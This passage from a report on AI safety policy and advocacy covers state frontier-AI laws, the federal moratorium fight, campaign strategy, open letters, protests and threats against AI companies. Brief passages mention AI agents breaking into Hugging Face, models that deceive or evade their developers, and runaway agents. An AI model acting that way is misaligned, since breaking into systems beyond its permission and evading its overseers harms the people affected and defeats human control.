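| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees generally | Protects staff who handle safety risks | No protection in the Act | As SB 53 |
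| Maximum fine | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The largest change is in what counts as breaking the law. Under SB 1047, a developer that released a dangerously capable model without adequate safeguards would have been in violation regardless of its paperwork. The later laws mostly require a developer to explain how it manages "catastrophic risk" and then do what it said. They define this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. That threshold is far below extinction, though the definition includes a model that evades its developer's control.

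SB 53 also sets lower fines than SB 1047 did. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company it can fine and a much smaller share for the leading ones. SB 53 is stricter in that the state can fine a company for a missing document even if nobody was in danger. But a start-up with little revenue is exempt from these fines, even if it trains a model above the threshold.

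Reporting deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Because nobody died or was physically injured, the break-in would probably count under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived their own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have covered any incident in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request, and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The break-in fits that description better. New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines than California but copied its narrow definition.

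### New York: a strong bill rewritten

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. As first introduced, it required safety plans, outside audits, whistleblower protection and prompt incident reports, and banned the release of unsafe models. Amendments removed the audits and the whistleblower clause before the legislature voted. Bores's office explained that state labour law already covered most of what the clause would have protected. When Bores later ran for Congress, the AI industry spent heavily to oppose him.

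The legislature passed the rest in June 2025. New York's governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Kathy Hochul used this power to propose replacing almost all of the bill's text with that of SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

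Hochul's stated reason was that the bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Technology companies also wanted changes, and Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to the conflict between the companies' pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The sponsors complained of millions of dollars in lobbying.

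The final deal removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and stopped covering distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate a powerful one. It also replaced a test based on training cost with California's revenue test. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that many AI companies raise huge sums from investors while earning little, and that the original test would have covered more Chinese developers.

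Legislators won some provisions back. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, even if they only reasonably believe one has occurred. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that strong efforts to extend this deadline to as many as 15 days failed. Developers must also describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, whereas California's law has them describe how they "approach" it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, can write further rules. Replacing New York's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries with California's 50 even made the text stricter.

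Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and the amendments the following March. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) was also pleased, because aligning the Act with California's law would reduce the differences between state rules.

### Illinois: the return of audits

Illinois enacted its law without an earlier veto. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced a bill modelled on the other states' laws in February 2026, and another version, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 to 5 in May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers.

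OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 less than two years earlier. It may have changed its position partly because federal rules looked unlikely to arrive soon. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists were urging states to create a "de facto" national standard. Companies that already had to comply with California's law had good reason to want other states to copy its text.

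The audits are also limited in scope. From 2028 each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has met the law's disclosure rules and followed its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. SB 1047's auditors would have had to check whether the developer was taking reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

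Lawmakers adjusted the audit rules after hearing from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The changes clarified who could be an auditor and how companies could protect their secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

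One clause in the text the Senate passed protects the audits against a weaker federal system. A developer may comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also requires independent audits.

### SB 53 in practice

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and an early dispute tested its central idea, that AI developers must follow their own safety frameworks. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied any violation and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

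Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law, whereas before it was only breaking a promise. Outsiders can now compare what the company published with what it did. But the company writes the framework itself, and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, developers have a reason to write vaguely.

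Outsiders can see much less of how companies report incidents. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Companies must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and those are confidential too. Until the anonymised summary appears, a lack of public incidents under SB 53 is little guide to how many have happened.

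### Did the veto help or hurt?

Critics can argue that the veto gave industry a law it found acceptable. The coalition behind SB 53 told legislators that its demands on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The veto also set back regulation in New York, where the legislature had passed a ban on releasing dangerous models and Hochul could replace it with SB 53's weaker text. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

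The more hopeful reading is that a strong bill, though defeated, made a moderate one possible, and that other states then improved on it. California supports the first claim. Newsom announced the expert group when he vetoed SB 1047, its report shaped SB 53, and the same senator and two of the same sponsors got the new bill passed. A disclosure law might have passed eventually without SB 1047, since the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks. But it would probably have come later, and Newsom would have had less reason to ask for the report.

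These readings compare SB 53 with different alternatives. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 but stronger than no law. SB 1047 probably helped to produce SB 53, but that does not mean the veto helped. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had audits and a ban on dangerous releases from the start, unless a court or Congress had intervened. Federal politicians soon tried to override state AI laws despite the milder approach.

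New York and Illinois went further than SB 53 in some ways. Both require faster incident reports, and Illinois also requires audits. These provisions give governments and the public more information. Taking the campaign to new states recovered these parts of the vetoed bill, but none of the three laws restored the shutdown requirement or the ban on releasing dangerous models.

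## Many approaches at once: the fight over a federal ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were still before their legislatures, so the ban could have stopped both. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

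The ban was a form of pre-emption, in which a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress usually pre-empts state rules by passing its own, but this bill would have put nothing in their place.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the moratorium a year earlier. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules and that China would gain from the confusion. According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, an essay on the vote, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed the moratorium.

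A budget bill suited the sponsors because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband and AI.

### The opposition

Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states objected to the ban, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to suicide. Musicians had an interest because Tennessee's ELVIS Act restricts AI copies of an artist's voice. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI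 moratorium* (2025) reports that more than 100 consumer and children's groups also opposed the ban, along with labour unions and religious organisations.

AI safety groups were a small part of this coalition. They included Encode, which had sponsored the California bills, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), formerly the Legal Priorities Project, which Bliss had studied. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* notes that Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in *The New York Times*.

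Opponents also used the Senate's procedure, warning that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, not just of $500 million in new money. This led to closer scrutiny by the parliamentarian, the official who applies the Byrd Rule. On Friday 27 June the parliamentarian let a narrower version stay, News From The States reports. Under that version, states that regulated AI would lose access to the $500 million. The challenge did not remove the ban, but it probably made the ban cheaper to defy. A rich state like California might have given up its share and regulated anyway.

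### The last three days

Republicans held 53 Senate seats. Even if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, they needed four Republican votes, because an amendment fails on a tie. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had already objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the loudest Republican critic, but on Sunday she agreed to a compromise with Cruz. It shortened the ban to five years and was meant to exempt laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses.

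The times below come mostly from the journalist Tina Nguyen's account for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

| Time (Washington) | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 29 June, 9:55 pm | LawAI publishes a criticism of the compromise |
| Monday, 8 am | Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, asks the podcaster Steve Bannon for airtime to attack it |
| Monday, daytime | Bannon's listeners call senators; Bannon speaks to Blackburn; advocacy groups circulate LawAI's analysis |
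| About 6 pm | Bannon announces that Blackburn has dropped the deal |
| 8 pm | Blackburn confirms it |
| 9 pm | Blackburn files an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the ban; Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, later joins |
| Tuesday 1 July, after 4 am | The Senate votes 99 to 1 |

The compromise listed the laws Blackburn wanted to keep, but LawAI noted that it seemed to protect them only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that a law like the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies and would probably fail that test. Even if a court ultimately read the phrase differently, companies could still sue to test its meaning.

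The contest was closer than the final count makes it look. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours pre-emption, said Republican leaders knew they had lost and asked everyone to vote the same way, to reunite the party before the vote on the whole bill. Chilson called it "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban. The only vote against removing it came from Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill and had taken little part in the dispute.

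### Which efforts were decisive?

Protests by governors, attorneys general and parents are probably why Cruz had to offer Blackburn a deal. Without them, the ten-year version of the ban might have passed before anyone discussed exemptions. But the protests had been going on for weeks when she made the deal, so they cannot explain why she abandoned it a day later.

Blackburn's statement fits both new developments in the 24 hours that mattered. She said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". LawAI thought the exemptions would fail to protect children and creators, and Davis and Bannon were complaining that technology companies silenced conservatives.

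Republican staff and conservative lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved all the credit. Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon persuaded her. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute supported the two men's account. His support carries some weight because his own side could have claimed the victory, though an advocate also has reason to flatter powerful new allies. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives the AI safety groups more credit and suggests Blackburn might not have changed her mind without their campaigning.

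The two efforts may have depended on each other. Davis told Bannon on Monday morning that the compromise was "actually worse than the original", which was close to LawAI's view of the new burden test. Nguyen doesn't say where Davis got the idea. A legal argument gave Blackburn a respectable reason to withdraw, and Bannon assured her that his audience would support her if she did. Bannon would have been harder to replace than LawAI, whose counterfactual influence was probably modest, since Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) attacked the same phrase on Monday.

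The number of calls seems less important. Davis said that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their senators. Even if all of these went to the 53 Republicans, each would have received about 170, fewer than a typical congressional office received on an ordinary working day in 2013. Republican senators may have cared more that the callers were the kind of voters who decide their party's primaries.

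Trump's silence may have mattered more than any of this. According to Cruz, the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and lobbyists expected him to endorse it at about 1 am on Tuesday, but he never did. Davis says he had urged Trump and his staff to stay out of it (Associated Press, *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025). Baumgartner and colleagues found that the administration's position is one of the better predictors of who wins, so an endorsement could well have won back Republicans. But the known accounts of these conversations come from people with an interest in the story.

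Hardly anyone in the debate mentioned extinction. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* says the moratorium's opponents talked about children, copyright, privacy and bias against conservatives. Transformer thinks the Senate would probably have passed a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, and calls the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. Its guess about the Senate can't be tested, but it fits with Blackburn's willingness to give up every other kind of AI law once she thought children and artists were protected.

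The opponents also had the advantage of defending the status quo. The sponsors had to get the ban past the parliamentarian, the Senate and then the House again, where Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene had threatened to vote against the whole bill. The opponents could defeat it by stopping it at any one of these stages. A group that wants a new law is in the sponsors' position, so it cannot expect the same methods to work as well.

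### Pre-emption since the vote

In November 2025, supporters of pre-emption tried to put similar language into the annual defence bill, according to UnHerd (2025). Bannon, Hawley and the governors of California, Florida and Arkansas again opposed them, and the attempt failed.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* described this one as an attempt to scare states out of regulating. The White House also directly pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

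The task force got a result in Colorado. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to block the state's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). The court seems to have acted on the agreement without deciding whether the law was valid. In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled on the suits (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

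Meanwhile the White House kept looking for votes. In March it published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and asked Congress to pass it by the end of the year, Proskauer (2026) reports. By summer it was offering to combine pre-emption with child-safety rules, a plan Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, attributes partly to the approaching midterm elections. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's were "impliedly preempted" where they conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such power.

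The leading bill in Congress is more moderate. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish how they manage risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers in those areas, which the California, New York and Illinois laws cover. States would keep their general laws and their protections for children.

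This resembles a trade that Transformer's *A deal not worth making* had recommended, in which safety advocates would accept pre-emption only of state laws on the most dangerous models, in return for federal rules on those models. A broader trade would give up the laws that their allies on child safety and copyright wanted, and those allies would be unlikely to help again.

By mid-September committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. Trahan then called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Nobody has settled who would judge whether a law is stricter. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that state laws will continue to differ but describes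 a federal standard as possible. As of early December Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI laws, and the main dispute was whether federal rules should be a minimum or a maximum.

### The arithmetic of parallel attempts

After the moratorium's defeat, trying many approaches at once looks appealing. Suppose a campaign can try ten approaches, each with an independent 5 percent chance of achieving its goal. The chance that all ten fail is about 60 percent (0.95^10), so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such odds for a real campaign.

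Real approaches often share an obstacle, such as a governor who will veto every version of a bill. Suppose such an obstacle makes all ten fail half the time, and each has a 10 percent chance of succeeding the rest of the time. Each approach still succeeds 5 percent of the time overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 33 percent.

Some approaches can also ruin the others, for example by turning a committee chair against the cause. If each approach has a 5 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of ruining the whole campaign, the campaign has about a 37 percent chance of winning. If the chance of ruin is also 5 percent, its chance of winning falls to 25 percent.

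A limited budget also weakens the case for trying many approaches. If spending the whole budget on one approach gives a group a 50 percent chance of success, and a tenth of the budget gives a tenth of that chance, then ten independent approaches would each have a 5 percent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds would be about 40 percent, so the group would do better to spend the whole budget on one.

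| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent approaches, 5% each | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |
| All fail together half the time, otherwise 10% each | 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) | 33% |
| 5% each, plus a 1% chance each of spoiling everything | 0.99¹⁰ − 0.94¹⁰ | 37% |
| Whole budget on one approach | given | 50% |
| Same budget split ten ways, proportional returns | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |

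The last comparison depends on how quickly returns diminish. Splitting the budget is better if each tenth of it gives more than about a 6.7 percent chance of success. That is plausible when the first few steps cost little, as with emails asking for meetings, but unlikely when a small effort achieves nothing, as with a lawsuit the group can afford to file but not finish.

Trying many approaches at once therefore suits a campaign whose approaches need few resources to start, fail for different reasons and do little damage when they fail, especially if one success is enough. Concentrating on a few is better when every route leads to the same veto point, when an approach needs a minimum of money or skill, or when one group's mistake would discredit the others. A group of five people usually has to concentrate, because each of ten approaches would get only half of one person's time.

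The simple formula fits the moratorium fight badly because it treats each approach as an independent chance of success, while the governors, LawAI and Bannon each seem to have made the others more effective. Nobody divided a fixed budget among them, either. Most already existed for other reasons and funded themselves, so building a broad coalition cost almost nothing extra.

The same arithmetic applies to supporters of pre-emption, who have tried a budget bill, a defence bill, lawsuits, an agency statement, a trade for child-safety rules and a moderate bipartisan bill. If each of these six attempts had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 47 percent. Defenders of state laws needed only one win in July 2025, but to keep those laws they have to defeat every attempt.

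### Learning from several attempts

A small group can still try several approaches if it keeps each trial small and uses the results to decide where to concentrate. ControlAI's briefings, for example, won far more signatures than its subscribers' emails did. A group that learned this early would know to assign its next employee to briefings, even allowing for the staff time they take.

Small trials can mislead the group in two ways. If an approach works 5 percent of the time, 20 attempts will produce no success in more than a third of cases, so the group may drop something useful. The group may also try many approaches and mistake a lucky one for a better one. Suppose ten kinds of email are equally good and each gets a reply from one legislator in five. If the group sends each kind to 20 legislators, there is about a 60 percent chance that at least one kind gets seven or more replies and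 seems better than the others. The group should therefore test the apparent winner again on new people before spending much on it.

People grow attached to their own projects, so it also helps to write a stopping rule before the trial begins. A group might decide to email 60 legislators and stop if fewer than six agree to meet. The rule has to count something frequent, such as meetings, because laws pass too rarely. But meetings are only an intermediate outcome, and a rule based on them may favour meetings that are easy to get. The group could base a second rule on whether anyone it met had acted within a year.

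Separate organisations can limit the damage when an attempt goes wrong. When the Center for AI Policy closed, ControlAI could carry on in Washington under its own name. Separate organisations can also reach different people. Many Republicans who trust Bannon would ignore a research institute, while lawyers would want to see its reasoning.

The separation is never complete, though. After the moratorium failed, Cruz blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but did not mention the Republican governors who had opposed him (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Opponents can associate a whole movement with whichever member is easiest to attack. Setting up one group under several names would not help, because anyone who discovered the arrangement would have reason to distrust all of them.

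### Can a bad start spoil later attempts?

Many people who fear extinction from AI have argued for waiting. If the public first hears the case from someone careless or strange, they may dismiss it, and a better advocate will later have to overcome that first impression. On this view, an early failure does harm beyond the money wasted on it, and a hundred clumsy experiments could leave few people who haven't already heard the case made badly.

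The experience of the moratorium's sponsors gives this argument some support. Jason Hausenloy, quoted in Transformer, thought the proposal might prove a major strategic mistake because it "awakened a new, populist coalition". When the sponsors tried again in November through the defence bill, their opponents were already organised. A milder first proposal might have attracted much less notice.

The reply is that advocates do not control when the public first hears about AI risk. People will learn about it from companies, journalists and incidents with runaway AI agents whether or not careful people are ready, so waiting may just let others make the first impression. Most failed attempts also go unnoticed because legislators have so little attention to spare. Predictions that an attempt will be embarrassing can also be wrong, as they were about ControlAI's statement on extinction.

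Both sides have a point, and much depends on the audience. A weak email to one of 650 MPs does almost no harm, and the group can send a better one to the next. A minister or committee chair may give a group only one meeting, and nobody else can take their place. A cautious group would therefore practise on people who can easily ignore it before approaching the few who decide. Public protest is harder to rehearse this way, because strangers see it at the same time as the people it is aimed at.

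## Pressing AI companies: open letters, protests and hunger strikes

Since 2023, some campaigners have used open letters, protests, hunger strikes and blockades to press AI companies directly to slow down, keep a promise or stop altogether. A company can change its plans much faster than Congress can pass a law, but it has no duty to answer and can always reply that its rivals would carry on without it.

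### Letters that companies signed and letters they ignored

Company leaders have mostly signed the letters that asked little of them.

| Date | Demand | Who signed at the leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | None of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | All three heads |
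| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 15 staff at the three companies, but no leaders |
| July 2026 | US support for tools that could slow AI development if necessary | More than 1,200 staff, including the head of Anthropic |

The Future of Life Institute published the first letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, calling on AI laboratories to pause and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. No laboratory paused, and Sam Altman said the next month that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI.

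The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement was one sentence long and proposed no remedy, so Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could sign it without changing what they did. It still helped campaigners, because ControlAI could later use it to show legislators that the people building AI shared the group's fear.

The October 2025 statement, again from the Future of Life Institute, attracted more than 100,000 signatures, from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry. Few came from the AI industry. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind, four at OpenAI and none at Meta or xAI. The only company head it lists is Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer z.AI.

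Nine months later, far more staff signed the fourth letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. That total is about seventy times the number who signed the call for a ban, though the later count covers all of Google.

The two letters differed in several ways. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, which alarmed many people in the industry. Signing was also safer for employees when their bosses approved, and more than a fifth of the signatories stayed anonymous. Most importantly, the letter didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said of the signatories he had talked to, "They don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option to pause later,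 with a neutral party checking that every company complied. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

A company that helps write a demand will presumably make it easy to meet. Even so, the letter moved the industry some way from its 2023 position. Staff and executives now accepted publicly that the world might need to slow AI down and could not yet do so. The earlier letters may have made this easier to admit, but the break-in explains the timing more simply.

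### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Center's three charges. Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as an advantage. In February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The Center also alleges that Anthropic has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

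The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the leaders of ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too. Verdon presumably objects to one company gaining so much power rather than to the speed of its research, so the signatories do not necessarily want the same rules.

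No direct reply from Anthropic is known, but its leaders had already answered parts of the criticism. In October, a draft bill leaked that the company had given to congressional offices. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, explained that the draft put published proposals into legal language and left out some things Anthropic wanted, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thought the bill was not clearly better than nothing because it would have overridden so much state law (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

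The charge of racing is harder to settle. Company leaders often argue that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Nate Soares, a signatory who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not reject this outright, but in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) he argues that a company that races for this reason must also do everything it can to change the conditions that force it to race. By that standard, Amodei's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* counts in Anthropic's favour, but abandoning the pledge to pause counts against it.

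Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion in the largest share sale in history, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Most buyers would have decided before the statement appeared, so the sale is a weak test of its effect. A bigger problem is that the statement asked people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power but named nothing the company could do to satisfy its critics.

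### PauseAI and Google's promise

PauseAI made a much more specific demand of Google. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, but stays within the law. The Future of Life Institute is now its largest funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI's protests have usually been small, with 25 to 40 people at a typical one in San Francisco.

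At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they tested their models for severe risks and any part outsiders played in the testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety document until weeks later, and the document at first gave little detail on outside testing. PauseAI called this a broken promise. On 30 June, about 60 people staged a mock trial of Google outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and *Business Insider* covered the protest.

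In August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians asked Google to publish its safety reports when a model became available to the public, and to name the outside testers. Google told *Time* that it was keeping its commitments and that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after release.

When Google launched Gemini 3 that November, it published a safety report and named several outside testers, including the British institute. This was close to what the letter had asked for. PauseAI may have had some influence, but journalists and researchers had made the same complaint in the spring, and California had just passed a law that would soon require such reports. It is unclear which of these mattered without access to Google's internal messages.

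Whatever the cause, Google could meet the demand without delaying a model, because it concerned the date and contents of a document. Google had also made the promise publicly, so PauseAI did not have to persuade anyone that AI might kill everyone.

### Hunger strikes and blockades

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the risk of extinction and call for an end to AI development. He received no response and stopped after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down", he told Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*).

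Two other men, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London that month. They asked Hassabis to say publicly that he would stop developing frontier models if every other major developer did the same. Trazzi stopped after a week and Sheremet after 16 days. The Verge and other outlets reported the strikes. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied in general terms that safety had always been a priority.

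The demand in London was milder, because Hassabis could have accepted it without giving up any advantage. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said, "I think so." The strikers had wanted roughly this answer, but Hassabis had long said he would prefer slower progress, so he might have given it without the hunger strike.

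Stop AI went further than PauseAI by breaking the law. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded it in 2024 after Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, expelled them for advocating civil disobedience. On 22 February 2025 members chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, the police told the protesters they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the pavement, but they refused.

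One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a woman in her sixties, planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a worse harm. Her lawyers wanted Altman to testify about the danger of AI. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served him with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The incident made national news, but a court cancelled the subpoena the next month.

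In 2026, a jury convicted Kaufmyn of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offences. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jurors did not accept that her fear of AI justified breaking the law. She received 14 days in jail. Before the trial, only *Gazetteer SF* had answered the group's emailed invitation to a press conference. When Kaufmyn went to jail in August, outlets in Britain and the Middle East covered the story, in IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) and Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). A week earlier, police had removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, according to Wilkins's *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026).

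Stop AI argues that its blockades gained attention around the world. The jailing drew that attention, but the coverage dealt largely with Kaufmyn's age and sentence, and OpenAI made no concession. Blocking a door makes a company lose a few hours. Civil disobedience has usually worked by causing its target much greater losses, or by winning over people who can apply pressure of their own.

### Threats and violence

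In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. Kaufmyn later appealed to him on a livestream to get in touch.

On 10 April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member of either group. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would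 get him banned, was firmly told yes, and stopped posting.

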